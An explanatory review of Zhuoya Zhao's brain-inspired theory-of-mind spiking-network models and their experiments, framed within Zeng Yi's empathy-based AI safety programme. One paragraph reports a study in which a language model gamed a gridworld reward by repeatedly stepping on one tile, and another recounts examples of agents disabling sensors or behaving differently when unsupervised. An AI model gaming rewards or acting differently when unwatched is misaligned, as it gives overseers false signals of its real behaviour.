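# Zhuoya Zhao's brain-inspired theory-of-mind models and the case for empathy in AI safety

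## Zhuoya Zhao, Zeng Yi's laboratory and the ideas they build on

Zhuoya Zhao works on brain-inspired artificial intelligence and is the lead author of three papers that try to give computer programs a theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. These programs are agents, meaning that they observe their surroundings, usually a small simulated world, and choose actions. Zhao wrote the papers at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, in the laboratory of Zeng Yi, who publishes in English as Yi Zeng. The work serves the argument that an AI which understands others, and one day cares about them, will be safer than one held in check only by outside rules.

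*A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presented ToM-SNN, a network that predicts whether another agent is about to come to harm. Zhuoya Zhao designed the study with Enmeng Lu and Zeng, and ran the experiments with Feifei Zhao. MAToM followed in 2023, with agents that predict one another's actions in cooperative and competitive games. ToCM, presented later that year in *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), represents the mental states of a whole group in one network. The paper lists the two Zhaos as equal contributors.

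The ToCM paper lists Zhao's affiliations as the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at the Institute of Automation and the School of Future Technology of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhao had the same affiliations in February 2024 as one of twenty authors of a long position paper, *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (Zeng, Feifei Zhao and colleagues, 2024). An undated page on the laboratory's website describes Zhao as a PhD candidate whose long-term goal is a theory-of-mind network for "safe and interpretable decision-making". Zhao is not an author of the group's January 2025 paper on altruism, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

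### Zeng Yi's programme

According to the BrainCog website, Zeng directs the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, and he is also founding director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the same institute. In May 2019 he led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles, a set of proposals for the research, governance and planning of AI. In July 2023 he warned the United Nations Security Council that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humans.

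The laboratory's research is meant to supply such a reason. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Zeng sets out a path from self-perception, through understanding others and sharing their emotions, to altruism and finally moral decisions. The 2024 position paper describes a similar progression through five levels of "self": perception and learning, the bodily self, the autonomous self, the social self and the conceptual self. Theory of mind and empathy belong to the social self, which Zeng and colleagues expect to lead to moral and ethical decisions. They also argue that no machine can really think without a sense of self. They draw on Descartes and on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who manipulates Chinese symbols by rule without understanding them. These arguments are philosophical, and Zhao's experiments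 don't test them.

Zhao's claims are much narrower than Zeng's. Zeng says his long-term aim is artificial brains for "conscious living becomings" in a society that humans and AI share. In its notice of Zhao's 2022 paper, *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others*, the ethics centre calls the work an effort towards "Brain-inspired Ethical AI". In the paper, Zhao and colleagues write about false beliefs and collisions and leave moral trade-offs to future work.

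### Understanding, sharing and helping

Psychologists test for theory of mind with false-belief tasks, in which someone believes something the observer knows to be false. The best known is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for it. The child saw the marble go into the box, but the right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Zeng, Yuxuan Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* that most four-year-olds get this right and most three-year-olds point to the box.

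The test depends on Sally being out of the room when the marble is moved. If she stayed and watched, a child with no notion of other minds could answer correctly by reporting where the marble is. Because she is absent, that answer is wrong, and the child has to hold back their own belief and answer from Sally's. *On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning* identifies this inhibition as necessary to pass the test.

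Early programs for such tasks used formal logic, and later ones used Bayesian models, which treat beliefs as probabilities. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind built ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict agents' behaviour by observing many of them, without having to perform that behaviour itself. Zeng's group instead makes the agent's own experience the main source of its guesses about others.

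Passing a false-belief test requires only understanding what someone else believes. Zeng's group calls this ability cognitive empathy, a term it uses as a synonym for theory of mind. The term makes the ability sound warmer than it is, since a swindler also needs to know what the victim believes. Affective empathy, which Zeng also calls emotional empathy, means sharing another's feeling, such as distress, rather than only knowing about it. Sharing a feeling is still different from helping, since someone can feel a stranger's pain and walk away, and a lifeguard can rescue a swimmer while feeling very little.

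Zeng's slides also separate the two kinds of empathy. They cite the 2020 theory-of-mind model for cognitive empathy and a 2022 model of robot pain by Hui Feng and Zeng for emotional empathy, and they describe the altruistic behaviour that follows from the pain model as "very initial". Zhao's three models are all on the cognitive side. MAToM uses the same kind of prediction in competition as in cooperation, and in ToM-SNN the rescue follows a fixed policy that takes over once the network predicts danger. So anyone who argues from Zhao's results to a caring AI has to find a motive to care elsewhere.

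### Spiking neurons and how they learn

A unit in an ordinary neural network takes in numbers and passes on a number. A unit in a spiking neural network behaves more like a nerve cell: it builds up charge and sends a brief pulse, a spike, when the charge passes a threshold. Zhao uses a standard version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$\tau_m \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + R\,I$$

Here $V$ is the neuron's voltage, $I$ the incoming current and $R$ the resistance of the cell membrane. The current raises the voltage while the leak pulls it back towards its resting value $V_{rest}$, and the time constant $\tau_m$ sets how quickly both happen.

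In ToM-SNN, a neuron's resting voltage is −75 millivolts, its threshold is −55 and its time constant is 20 milliseconds. If a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by 30 millivolts if the neuron didn't fire, the neuron reaches the threshold after about 22 milliseconds, fires, resets and starts again. With twice the input, it fires after about 8 milliseconds. An input that can raise the voltage by only 15 millivolts never makes it fire, because the voltage levels off at −60.

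Learning means changing the strength, or weight, of the connections between neurons. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) changes weights according to the order of spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the connection gets stronger, and if it fires shortly after, the connection gets weaker. The effect shrinks as the time between the two spikes grows. With the values Zhao and colleagues chose, a sender that fires 5 milliseconds early contributes +0.72, and one that fires 5 milliseconds late contributes −0.08, so the rule strengthens connections much more than it weakens them.

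STDP on its own has no idea whether the result was any good. Reward-modulated STDP, or R-STDP, adds that. The spike pair no longer changes the weight directly but leaves a temporary mark on the connection, the eligibility trace $e$, which decays with its own time constant $\tau_e$. The weight $w$ moves only when a reward $r$ arrives, at a rate equal to the product of the two:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\frac{e}{\tau_e} + \text{STDP}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = e\,r$$

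The STDP term applies only when a spike occurs. On this account, the chemical messenger dopamine serves as $r$ in the brain.

For example, a network might have to guess another agent's next step. A neuron for "the other agent is beside the wall" fires 5 milliseconds before a neuron for "it will step left", and the trace between them jumps to 0.72. The agent does step left, and a reward of +1 arrives 5 milliseconds later. ToM-SNN sets $\tau_e$ at 5 milliseconds, so the trace has decayed to about 0.27 by then, and the connection strengthens at that rate. If the agent had stepped right, a reward of −1 would have weakened the connection just as fast. With these settings, the trace can link an act to its outcome only over a short delay. If the reward came after 25 milliseconds instead of 5, it would have almost no effect, because the trace would have fallen below 0.005.

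Zhao and colleagues prefer these rules because they consider them closer to biology than backpropagation, the usual training method, which sends errors backwards through the whole network. They also call the model interpretable. The spikes seem to contribute little to this interpretability, which comes from building the network in separate modules whose outputs each have a meaning, such as a predicted action. A network of ordinary units could be built the same way.

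R-STDP is one way to do reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward, which the designer sets high for desired outcomes. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to bring in more reward. This is harder when several agents learn at once, because each is part of the others' surroundings and keeps changing, so an action that earned a high reward earlier may stop doing so. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a practical reason for theory of mind, since an agent that can infer what the others are trying to do can cope with the changes they cause.

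### BrainCog

The group shares a toolkit called BrainCog, an open-source platform for building spiking networks and simulating brains. *Brain-Cog* (Zeng, Dongcheng Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the platform, and Zhuoya Zhao is one of the paper's nineteen authors. BrainCog runs on PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, and provides ready-made neuron models, learning rules (including STDP and R-STDP) and ways of turning data into spikes. The group uses these parts to build networks modelled on 28 brain areas, for tasks that range from recognising images to composing melodies.

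Its social-cognition part has two pathways, one for the robot's own body and one for theory of mind. In the first, three identical robots wave their arms at random in front of a mirror, and each learns how its arm movements look. Each can then pick out its own reflection, because only one image moves as it predicts. The second reuses the modules of Zhao's ToM-SNN, along with a version of its rescue experiment.

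The platform's method for taking another agent's perspective is simple enough to do by hand. One grid has a 1 in every cell the other agent can see and a 0 elsewhere. A second grid has a 1 in every cell that holds an object. Cells with a 1 in both grids hold the objects the other agent knows about. Objects hidden behind a wall are left out, so the other agent falsely believes the path is clear. But the observer must already know the whole layout, including the walls, which is a demanding requirement outside a toy world.

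MAToM depends on the platform as well. The installation instructions for the *MAToM* code begin with downloading BrainCog.

### The 2020 Brain-ToM model

Zhao's first model grew out of Brain-ToM, which Zeng's group published in 2020 without Zhao. Brain-ToM is a spiking network for a humanoid robot, with modules named after the brain areas that are active in scans when people think about other minds. Its task was the false-belief test.

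Conventional recognition software processes the robot's camera images to identify who is present, where the object and the boxes are, and whether anyone is wearing a blindfold or has turned around. A module modelled on the temporo-parietal junction sorts this information into facts about the self and facts about the other. When the two conflict, a module modelled on the inferior frontal gyrus suppresses the robot's own perspective so that the other's is passed on first. Two small trained networks then infer what the other could see and where the other must think the object is. The robot stores two beliefs, its own and the other's. If they conflict and the question concerns the other, a second round of inhibition suppresses the robot's own belief before the robot points.

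The robot learns from its own experience. Over 160 training trials, it learns when it can and cannot see an object, for instance from behind a blindfold. In another 50 trials, it learns that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight.

The main test adapts an experiment on 18-month-old infants. Zeng and colleagues trained one group of robots with an opaque blindfold and another with a see-through blindfold that looked identical. A robot then watched a toy ladybird go into a yellow box. The experimenters held the blindfold in front of a second, blue robot, moved the ladybird to a green box and took the blindfold away. When asked where the ladybird was "according to the blue robot", robots trained with the opaque blindfold pointed to the yellow box, while those trained with the see-through one pointed to the green box. Both groups pointed to the green box when asked for their own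 view. The robot passed all 20 repetitions, and all 20 of a second test in which the blue robot turned its back instead.

The design is neat because both groups saw exactly the same scene, so only their own past experience could account for the different answers. When the blindfold lay on the desk, or anywhere else it blocked nobody's view, the robots correctly concluded that the blue robot had seen the move, so they were not just reacting to the sight of a blindfold.

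The group also deliberately damaged the model. With two or fewer working neurons in the hidden layer of the network that handles seeing, the robot could still learn what a blindfold did to its own view but could no longer apply this to the other robot. Cutting the inhibitory connections to the perspective module made it fail the test because its own viewpoint interfered with its representation of the other's. When only the later inhibitory connections were cut, it still had the right belief about the other robot but gave the wrong answer, because its own belief overrode that one when it pointed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that toddlers who fail the harder versions of the task may likewise understand but be unable to hold back the response.

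This is interesting as a hypothesis about toddlers, but 20 out of 20 is weaker evidence of a general ability than it sounds. The scene follows a script, and the wording of the question determines which stored belief the robot tries to report. The designers built the separation of self and other, and the inhibition, into the wiring. Learning took place only in the two small networks for seeing and for object permanence, and all other connection weights stayed fixed.

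Zhao and colleagues acknowledged their model's limitations. A Brain-ToM agent can only make inferences about agents that are the same as itself, so it cannot tell a reckless agent from a careful one. The part of the model that represents the prefrontal cortex, where people are thought to simulate the decisions of others, does not learn. The model also has no system for acting on its inferences, so a robot that infers the blue robot is about to look in the wrong box can only point.

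## The 2022 model that notices when another agent is in danger

ToM-SNN adds the step that Brain-ToM lacks. An agent using it infers what another agent can and cannot see, predicts that agent's next move, and steps in if the move would end in a collision. Zhao and colleagues present this as a contribution to AI safety in the sense that one agent keeps another from being harmed by its own false beliefs or bad policy. They have self-driving cars and service robots in mind, and they hope the same ability might one day protect people.

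### Two kinds of safety problem

Most AI safety research, including the two lists of problems that Zhao and colleagues cite, is about the agent's own conduct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect), disable its own vision if its reward depends on finding no mess (reward hacking), or try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet while it is still learning (a failure of safe exploration). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) covers similar problems in small grid games and adds others, such as whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is away.

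Zhao and colleagues leave the faulty agent as it is and have another agent try to keep it safe. The closest idea in the older list is under side effects, where Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent should understand everyone around it well enough to avoid harming their interests. That suggestion concerns harm the agent itself might do, while a ToM-SNN agent tries to prevent accidents it would have had no part in causing.

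An agent could be good at noticing when others are in danger and still game its own reward, so the new idea doesn't replace the old ones, and the old problems remain. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models through text versions of the gridworlds. (This is Xuandong Zhao of Berkeley, who is not in Zeng's group.) In a boat race that rewards stepping on arrow tiles, GPT-5-mini stopped going round the course and repeatedly stepped on and off a single tile to collect the reward. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between that reward and the intended behaviour grew.

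### How the model works

ToM-SNN has four modules, each imitating the supposed function of one or more brain areas. Three of them learn, and each of these is a simple network with one layer of input neurons connected directly to one layer of output neurons. Every possible answer has its own group of six output neurons, and the network chooses the answer whose group fires the most spikes. This is a form of population coding, and *Corrigendum* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) later added a missing citation for it.

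Suppose a bystander can see two pedestrians walking towards the same corner from different sides of a wall, which hides them from each other.

The perspective-taking module represents the temporo-parietal junction and the inferior frontal gyrus. It takes in what the bystander knows about itself and the others. As in Brain-ToM, it suppresses the bystander's own viewpoint, and it estimates that the second pedestrian can see the wall and an empty path, but not the first pedestrian. Its connection weights are fixed, so it does not learn.

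The policy inference module represents the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It takes in the visible agents' positions at the current and previous steps, along with its previous output, and classifies the pedestrian as reckless, experienced or cautious. It is trained with R-STDP, using a reward that ranges from +1 for the right type to −1 for a wrong one.

The next module, action prediction, represents the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. It combines the estimated view with the inferred type and outputs one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay. R-STDP trains this module too, with a reward of +1 if the pedestrian then takes the predicted action and −1 if not.

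The bystander then combines the predicted action with what it knows about the grid to work out the pedestrian's next position and surroundings. The state evaluation module, which represents the anterior cingulate cortex, labels this next state safe or unsafe. It has 588 input neurons (12 for each of the grid's 49 cells) and 12 output neurons. It learns by STDP without a reward signal, which Zhao and colleagues consider sufficient because there are only two possible labels.

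In the example, an experienced pedestrian avoids anyone it can see, but it believes the path is clear. The model therefore predicts that the pedestrian will walk on into the corner, and labels the result unsafe. A cautious pedestrian in the same spot would move away from the wall, which the model would label safe.

If the other agent is labelled safe, the bystander carries on towards its own goal, using a separate decision module already trained by R-STDP. If the other agent is labelled unsafe, a fixed helping policy takes over and the bystander stops the pedestrian from moving on. The group introduced learned motives to help only in later work.

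The modular design makes mistakes easier to trace. If the bystander fails to help, a researcher can check whether it got the pedestrian's view, type or next action wrong, and can retrain one module without changing the others. But the training depends on information that would be hard to get outside a simulation. Rewarding the policy inference module requires knowing each pedestrian's true type, which Zhao and colleagues know because they created the pedestrians. Real pedestrians aren't labeled by type, and many would not fit any of the three.

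### The experiment

The test world is a grid of 7 by 7 cells with walls that block both movement and sight. It holds three agents, a bystander and two pedestrians, each with its own goal to reach. The three types of pedestrian differ in the rewards that shaped them. A reckless agent gets a reward only for approaching its goal:

$$r = \frac{D_{t-1} - D_t}{D_{t-1}}$$

Here $D_t$ is its distance from the goal at time $t$. Moving from five cells away to four earns 0.2, and moving further away earns a negative reward. An experienced agent has the same incentive, plus a penalty of −5 for any collision, so it learns to avoid the agents it can see. A cautious agent also has the collision penalty, and next to a wall its reward comes from moving away from the wall, because something might be hidden behind it.

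The reckless pedestrian is an example of the older kind of safety problem. Its reward doesn't account for other agents, which is the sort of mistake that Amodei and colleagues describe under side effects, and the designers could fix it by adding the collision penalty. The experienced pedestrian is a better test of the new idea because it has a sensible reward and is still in danger when a wall hides another agent. It is also a better test of theory of mind, because a reckless pedestrian ignores other agents, so a bystander can predict a crash without working out what the pedestrian can see.

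Zhao and colleagues trained the model for 300 episodes in random grids that held either two agents or one agent and some walls. The test grids held all three agents, and their walls and starting positions were not exactly the same as in training. The first pedestrian and the bystander were always reckless. The second pedestrian was reckless, experienced or cautious, and each type was tested in 100 random trials. The bystander had to infer this type from part of the pedestrian's earlier path.

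Every agent starts with 50 points and loses some along the way:

$$P = \max(50 - 3t - L_{collision} - L_{help},\; 0)$$

Each time step $t$ takes 3 points off an agent's score, a collision takes off 40 and helping takes off 10. A bystander that reaches its goal in four steps scores 38, or 28 if it stops to help. An agent that collides on a four-step trip would score −2, which the formula raises to 0.

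These are the bystander's average scores with each model:

| Second pedestrian | Reckless | Experienced | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-SNN | 35.93 ± 3.83 | 37.28 ± 2.42 | 37.76 ± 0.82 |
| Brain-ToM | 36.00 ± 3.74 | 36.18 ± 3.77 | 36.26 ± 3.58 |

Helping can only lower the bystander's score in this table, so a higher score does not mean a better rescuer. A bystander that ignored everybody would probably score highest, at around 38. The table is useful for showing how scores change from one type of pedestrian to the next.

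Zhao and colleagues do not say how many times the bystander helped, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If the ToM-SNN bystander never helped a cautious pedestrian, and the only effect of helping the others was to lose 10 points each time, then each rescue in 100 trials lowers its average by 0.1. The reckless score is 1.83 below the cautious one, which implies about 18 rescues, and the experienced score is 0.48 below it, which implies about 5. The estimate of 18 also fits the spread of the scores, since it would produce a standard deviation of about 3.8, very close to the figure in the table. On the same assumptions, the Brain-ToM bystander helped about 18, 16 and 15 times.

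So ToM-SNN helps selectively, while Brain-ToM is barely selective, probably because a Brain-ToM agent can only reason about agents like itself. The bystander is reckless, so under Brain-ToM it expects everyone else to be reckless and steps in about equally often for all three types of pedestrian. The two models score almost the same with reckless pedestrians, where that expectation is correct.

### Did the help work?

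The table doesn't show whether the rescues prevented any collisions, so Zhao and colleagues use histograms to compare pedestrians whose bystander had the ToM-SNN model with pedestrians whose bystander didn't. They report that the model clearly reduced the risk for reckless and experienced pedestrians and made almost no difference for cautious ones. Most pedestrians scored either zero or above 23. With ToM-SNN, fewer reckless and experienced pedestrians scored zero, and more reckless ones scored high. This is the paper's most important result, and it should have had its own table giving the number of collisions in each condition.

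Cautious pedestrians sometimes collided, and the bystander almost never helped them. Zhao and colleagues argue that these cases can be ignored because a cautious policy sometimes behaves erratically in random environments. That seems too generous, since an erratic pedestrian who walks into someone still needed help, and the model predicted that it would be safe.

Good selective help means stepping in when there is a need and otherwise staying out of the way, so a low number of rescues could come from good judgement or from missing the danger. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures the two abilities separately. Its simulated household robot must step in when a person's false belief or unvoiced goal gets in the way of a task. In one example, David looks for an apple in the wrong place. The robot should do nothing while his mistake is harmless, and fetch the apple from the refrigerator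 once he fails to find it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly stayed out of the way in 99.51% of the episodes where nobody needed help, but stepped in at the right time in only 10.59% of the episodes where somebody did. Another model, OneThinker, scored 100% on the first measure because it never stepped in.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, MindClaw, stepped in at the right time in 35.71% of the cases that needed it and completed the task in 14.36% of episodes. It keeps a table that records where things are separately from where each person believes they are. Without this table, it completed no tasks. This gives some support to the basic design of Zeng's group, which also keeps the observer's knowledge separate from the other agent's. MindClaw's low success rates also suggest that the problem gets much harder when an agent has to watch a changing household and work out what help to give, instead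 of labelling the next state of a small grid.

### Would a simpler predictor do as well?

The experiment compared a bystander using ToM-SNN with one that lacked the model and one that used Brain-ToM. It did not include a conventional collision predictor. The simplest such predictor would assume that the pedestrian will repeat its last move, and would raise the alarm if that leads to a crash. It would need no training and would not have to represent beliefs or policy types.

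A much simpler system had already done something very similar on real robots. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a humanoid robot that watches a second robot, standing in for a human, and predicts that it will keep its speed and direction unless something is in the way. When the second robot headed for danger, the first left its own route and cut across the second's path. The second robot stopped to avoid a collision, and the first went on to its goal. In some versions, the first robot also helped selectively. It could call out "danger!", and if the second answered that it had understood, the first reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it carry on.

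Zhao and colleagues object that the experiments in this work do not test whether the robot can handle a conflict between its own perspective and another's. The criticism is fair, and Winfield also concedes that the model falls far short of a full theory of mind. But the objection only explains why ToM-SNN might do better, and a direct comparison would have shown whether it does.

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that assuming people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction could predict their movement better than the best neural networks of the time. Learned predictors have improved since then. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a learned predictor that takes pedestrians' intentions into account was more accurate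 than the constant-velocity rule in eight of ten tests, though the rule was more accurate in one test with a dense crowd.

In the ToM-SNN grid, the simple rule should do well with reckless pedestrians, which head for their goals regardless, and worse with experienced ones. An experienced pedestrian will step aside if it can see another agent ahead, so predicting that it will walk straight on raises a false alarm. If a wall hides the other agent, the pedestrian will walk on and the alarm will be correct. The purpose of perspective taking is to tell these two situations apart. On the estimate above, though, ToM-SNN intervened for experienced pedestrians only about 5 times in 100 trials, which is very little data on the most important part of the model.

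The comparison with Brain-ToM doesn't show what perspective taking adds, because both models suppress the bystander's own perspective in the same way. They differ here mainly in that ToM-SNN can tell one type of pedestrian from another. Zhao and colleagues could have tested perspective taking by switching it off, so that the bystander assumed everyone could see whatever it saw. If the theory is right, that bystander would expect experienced pedestrians to avoid agents they can't see, and would fail to warn them.

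### One danger at a time

Zhao and colleagues call the model rational because it helps others as much as possible while keeping its own losses small. It loses fewer points than Brain-ToM with experienced and cautious pedestrians, but only because it labels fewer of them unsafe. Its fixed rule does not weigh the points lost by helping against the benefit, so it would trigger the same rescue however many points the bystander lost. The calculation would be simple. A rescue takes 10 points from the bystander, and a collision takes 38 from a pedestrian on a four-step trip, so helping improves their combined score if more than about one rescue in four prevents a crash.

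The authors acknowledge that the risk they studied is "relatively single" and that only one risk arises at a time. The only danger in the grid is a collision, and the bystander never has to choose whom to save. Winfield reports on a robot that had no rule for choosing between two others heading for danger at once. In three of five trials, it set off towards one and then switched to the other. The robot re-evaluated its options about once a second, and Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive".

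Zhao and colleagues hope to improve the model's understanding of actions by drawing on the mirror neuron system, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. They also want to extend the model to moral uncertainty, where an agent is unsure which ethical theory is right and has to find "intuitively reasonable trade-offs" between them. To do that, the model would have to recognise more than one kind of harm and compare them, and ToM-SNN can do neither.

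## Later models for cooperation, competition and rescue

ToM-SNN predicts another agent's next move only to find out whether it will end in a collision, and a fixed policy then provides the help. Agents can also use prediction to cooperate or compete. A driver who can tell that the car ahead is about to pull out might slow down to let it in or speed up to block it. In Zhao's two models from 2023, agents predict one another to earn more reward for themselves or their team. Zeng's group has since returned to modeling rescue, without Zhao, and uses the reward itself to motivate helping.

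### MAToM: predicting teammates and rivals

MAToM combines a spiking network that predicts what other agents will do with a decision module that uses these predictions to help choose the agent's own action. For example, if two agents are heading for the same target, one that predicts this can switch to a different target.

The network's Self-MAToM module makes predictions from the agent's own experience, in effect working out what the agent would do in another agent's place. Its Other-MAToM module uses observations of how the other agents behave.

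These two methods should fail in different situations. Self-MAToM can guess what a complete stranger will do, but it will guess poorly if the stranger is very different from the agent using it. A small, fast agent that assumes a large, slow teammate has the same abilities will expect the teammate to reach targets that it can't get to in time. Other-MAToM can learn about such differences, but it has to watch the teammate first, and its predictions go out of date if the teammate is still learning too.

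MAToM agents earned more reward than conventional multi-agent learners in both cooperative and competitive tasks. Predicting that another agent will go left is as useful against a rival as with a teammate, and only the predicting agent's reward determines whether it makes way or cuts the other off.

Good teamwork does not prove that an agent has a theory of mind. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, artificial predators learned to hunt together using only a mapping from states to actions, with no explicit mechanism comparable to theory of mind. MAToM's results are evidence that explicit predictions can help a team, but agents may also cooperate without them.

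Inference about others can also help an agent decide when to cooperate. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent that cooperates with others only if it infers that they are like itself. In their evolutionary simulations, this agent led cooperation to emerge. Its policy depends on inferring accurately what others are like.

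### ToCM: one model for the whole team

Predicting every agent separately takes more computation as a team grows. If each member kept its own model of each teammate, a team of four would need 12 models and a team of ten would need 90. ToCM replaces them with a single network that the whole team shares. Each agent feeds in its own observations, and the network's size does not depend on the number of agents. The idea comes from psychology, where "theory of collective mind" means a person's sense of what "we", the group, perceive and think.

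The network's encoder compresses the agents' observations into a short list of numbers, which Zhao and colleagues call the collective mental state. A predictor combines this state with the agents' actions and a memory of earlier steps to estimate the team's next state. A decoder then turns the estimate into predicted observations, actions and rewards.

The training objective comes from the free-energy principle, a theory in neuroscience which holds that brains work to reduce surprise. If $o$ is what the agents observe, $s$ is the hidden state behind it and $q(s)$ is the model's guess about that state, the free energy is:

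$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big)$$

The first term is the surprise, which is high when the model considered the observation unlikely. The second measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities for $s$ given the observation, and is zero when they match. Neither can be calculated directly, because $p(o)$ is unknown. But Bayes' rule says that $p(s \mid o) = p(o \mid s)\,p(s)/p(o)$, and when this is substituted into the second term, $p(o)$ cancels out:

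$$F = -E_q[\ln p(o \mid s)] + D_{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big)$$

The model can calculate both terms. The first is a prediction error, which is 0.69 if the model gave the actual observation a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 if it gave a probability of 0.9. The second penalizes estimates that are far from the model's prediction before the observation. ToCM uses both terms at every time step and adds similar error terms for actions and rewards.

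The agents play the game for a while, and the network learns from the recorded play to predict observations and rewards. The agents then train against these predictions before they go back to the real game. Zhao and colleagues call this an imaginative space. It lets agents learn more from each real step, as long as the predictions are good. During play, each agent also bases its decision on both the current observation and the predicted next one.

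The name "collective mental state" is debatable. Zhao and colleagues judge the state by how well it predicts observations, because they cannot observe mental states directly. In an example with three agents, the predictions stayed close to the real observations over all 25 steps of an episode. That is good evidence that the state usefully summarizes the situation, but a summary of positions and speeds could produce similar predictions without representing what any agent believes.

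*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) takes an approach that is easier to inspect. Its network uses a partner's behavior in the cooking game Overcooked to estimate the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile. A person can read these probabilities and see where they are wrong. But the designers have to write the list in advance and take the correct labels from the game, much as ToM-SNN needed each pedestrian's true type.

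### Navigation and StarCraft

ToCM's simpler tests are navigation tasks in which a team has to cover as many targets as it has members. The agents share a reward, so it is wasteful for two of them to head for the same target. One version uses two, three or four identical agents. A mixed version uses two or four agents, half large and slow, half small and fast. Both versions are fully observable, so no agent can have a false belief about where the others are. The agents have to guess each other's goals, which is part of theory of mind, but the tasks include nothing like the Sally-Anne test.

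After 300,000 training steps, ToCM scored −137.64 in navigation with three agents, against −203.10 for MAToM (higher is better). In mixed navigation with four agents, ToCM scored 108.98 and MAToM 36.81. ToCM was ahead in all five navigation tasks, though its results varied more between runs.

These differences are large, but they come from a short training period, when practice in imagination should help most. They don't show which model would be better after longer training. The two models also differ in several ways, so the scores can't show how much of the benefit comes from the shared representation and how much from the extra practice.

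The harder tests are battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents see only part of the field. The agents cooperate to destroy an enemy that the game controls, so these tests also involve competition. Building the imaginative space while learning to fight was inefficient, so Zhao and colleagues trained ToCM for 200,000 steps beforehand. They also trained it on one battle and reused what it had learned in two others, where the agents learned faster than they did from scratch. ToCM did better than four widely used learning methods, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it against theory-of-mind models from other groups. They argue that most of those models run only in small, specially designed grids.

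ToCM is also less brain-like than ToM-SNN. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the StarCraft tasks needed ordinary deep networks, so they ran a non-spiking version alongside the spiking one. Even in the spiking version, only the network that chooses actions uses spikes, and it learns through surrogate gradients instead of R-STDP. Surrogate gradients replace the sudden jump of a spike with a smooth curve so that the network can be trained by backpropagation, which the 2022 paper had avoided as less biological. The main argument for spikes is now that they use little energy and suit specialised chips, which could be useful in robots.

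### Smashing the vat

Agents that predict each other well are not necessarily kind. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024), Feifei Zhao, Feng and colleagues describe research that uses theory of mind to make teams more efficient, including their own group's spiking models, as "not directly related to altruistic decision making".

Tong and colleagues, who cite both ToM-SNN and MAToM, try to make that connection. Their experiment is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Breaking the vat was right because it saved the child, but would have been wrong without such a reason. An agent that copies him has to weigh the rescue, the damage and its own current task against one another.

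In the grid version, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can move in four directions, stay put, or smash every vat next to it. It can also walk into a vat, but then it is stuck there until the episode ends. This gives the agent its own experience of being trapped. The game itself gives no points for a rescue and no penalty for breaking a vat.

The agent gets its concern for others from 30 imaginary versions of the same grid, each with its own random rewards. It uses its real experience to estimate how much reward it could get in each version. If one version gives the highest reward for standing in the top corner, a free agent can walk there, but an agent stuck in a vat can't. Another version might give the highest reward inside the vat, so being stuck there wouldn't reduce the agent's reward. Across all 30, being stuck is usually bad because it closes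 off most of the options. The method adapts attainable utility preservation, an earlier method for avoiding side effects.

To value another agent's situation, the agent applies these estimates to the other's position. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$ in imaginary version $i$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the empathy term is:

$$R_{emp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s^{others},a) - Q_i(s^{others},\varnothing)\big)$$

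The term is positive when an action leaves the other agent better off than inaction would. The side-effect term $R_{nse}$ makes the same comparison from the agent's own position but counts only losses. Smashing a vat rules out every future in which that vat is whole, so it registers as a loss. The agent then learns from a combination of both terms and the ordinary reward $R_{env}$:

$$R_{total} = \frac{R_{env} - \alpha R_{nse} + \beta R_{emp}}{(\alpha+\beta)/2}$$

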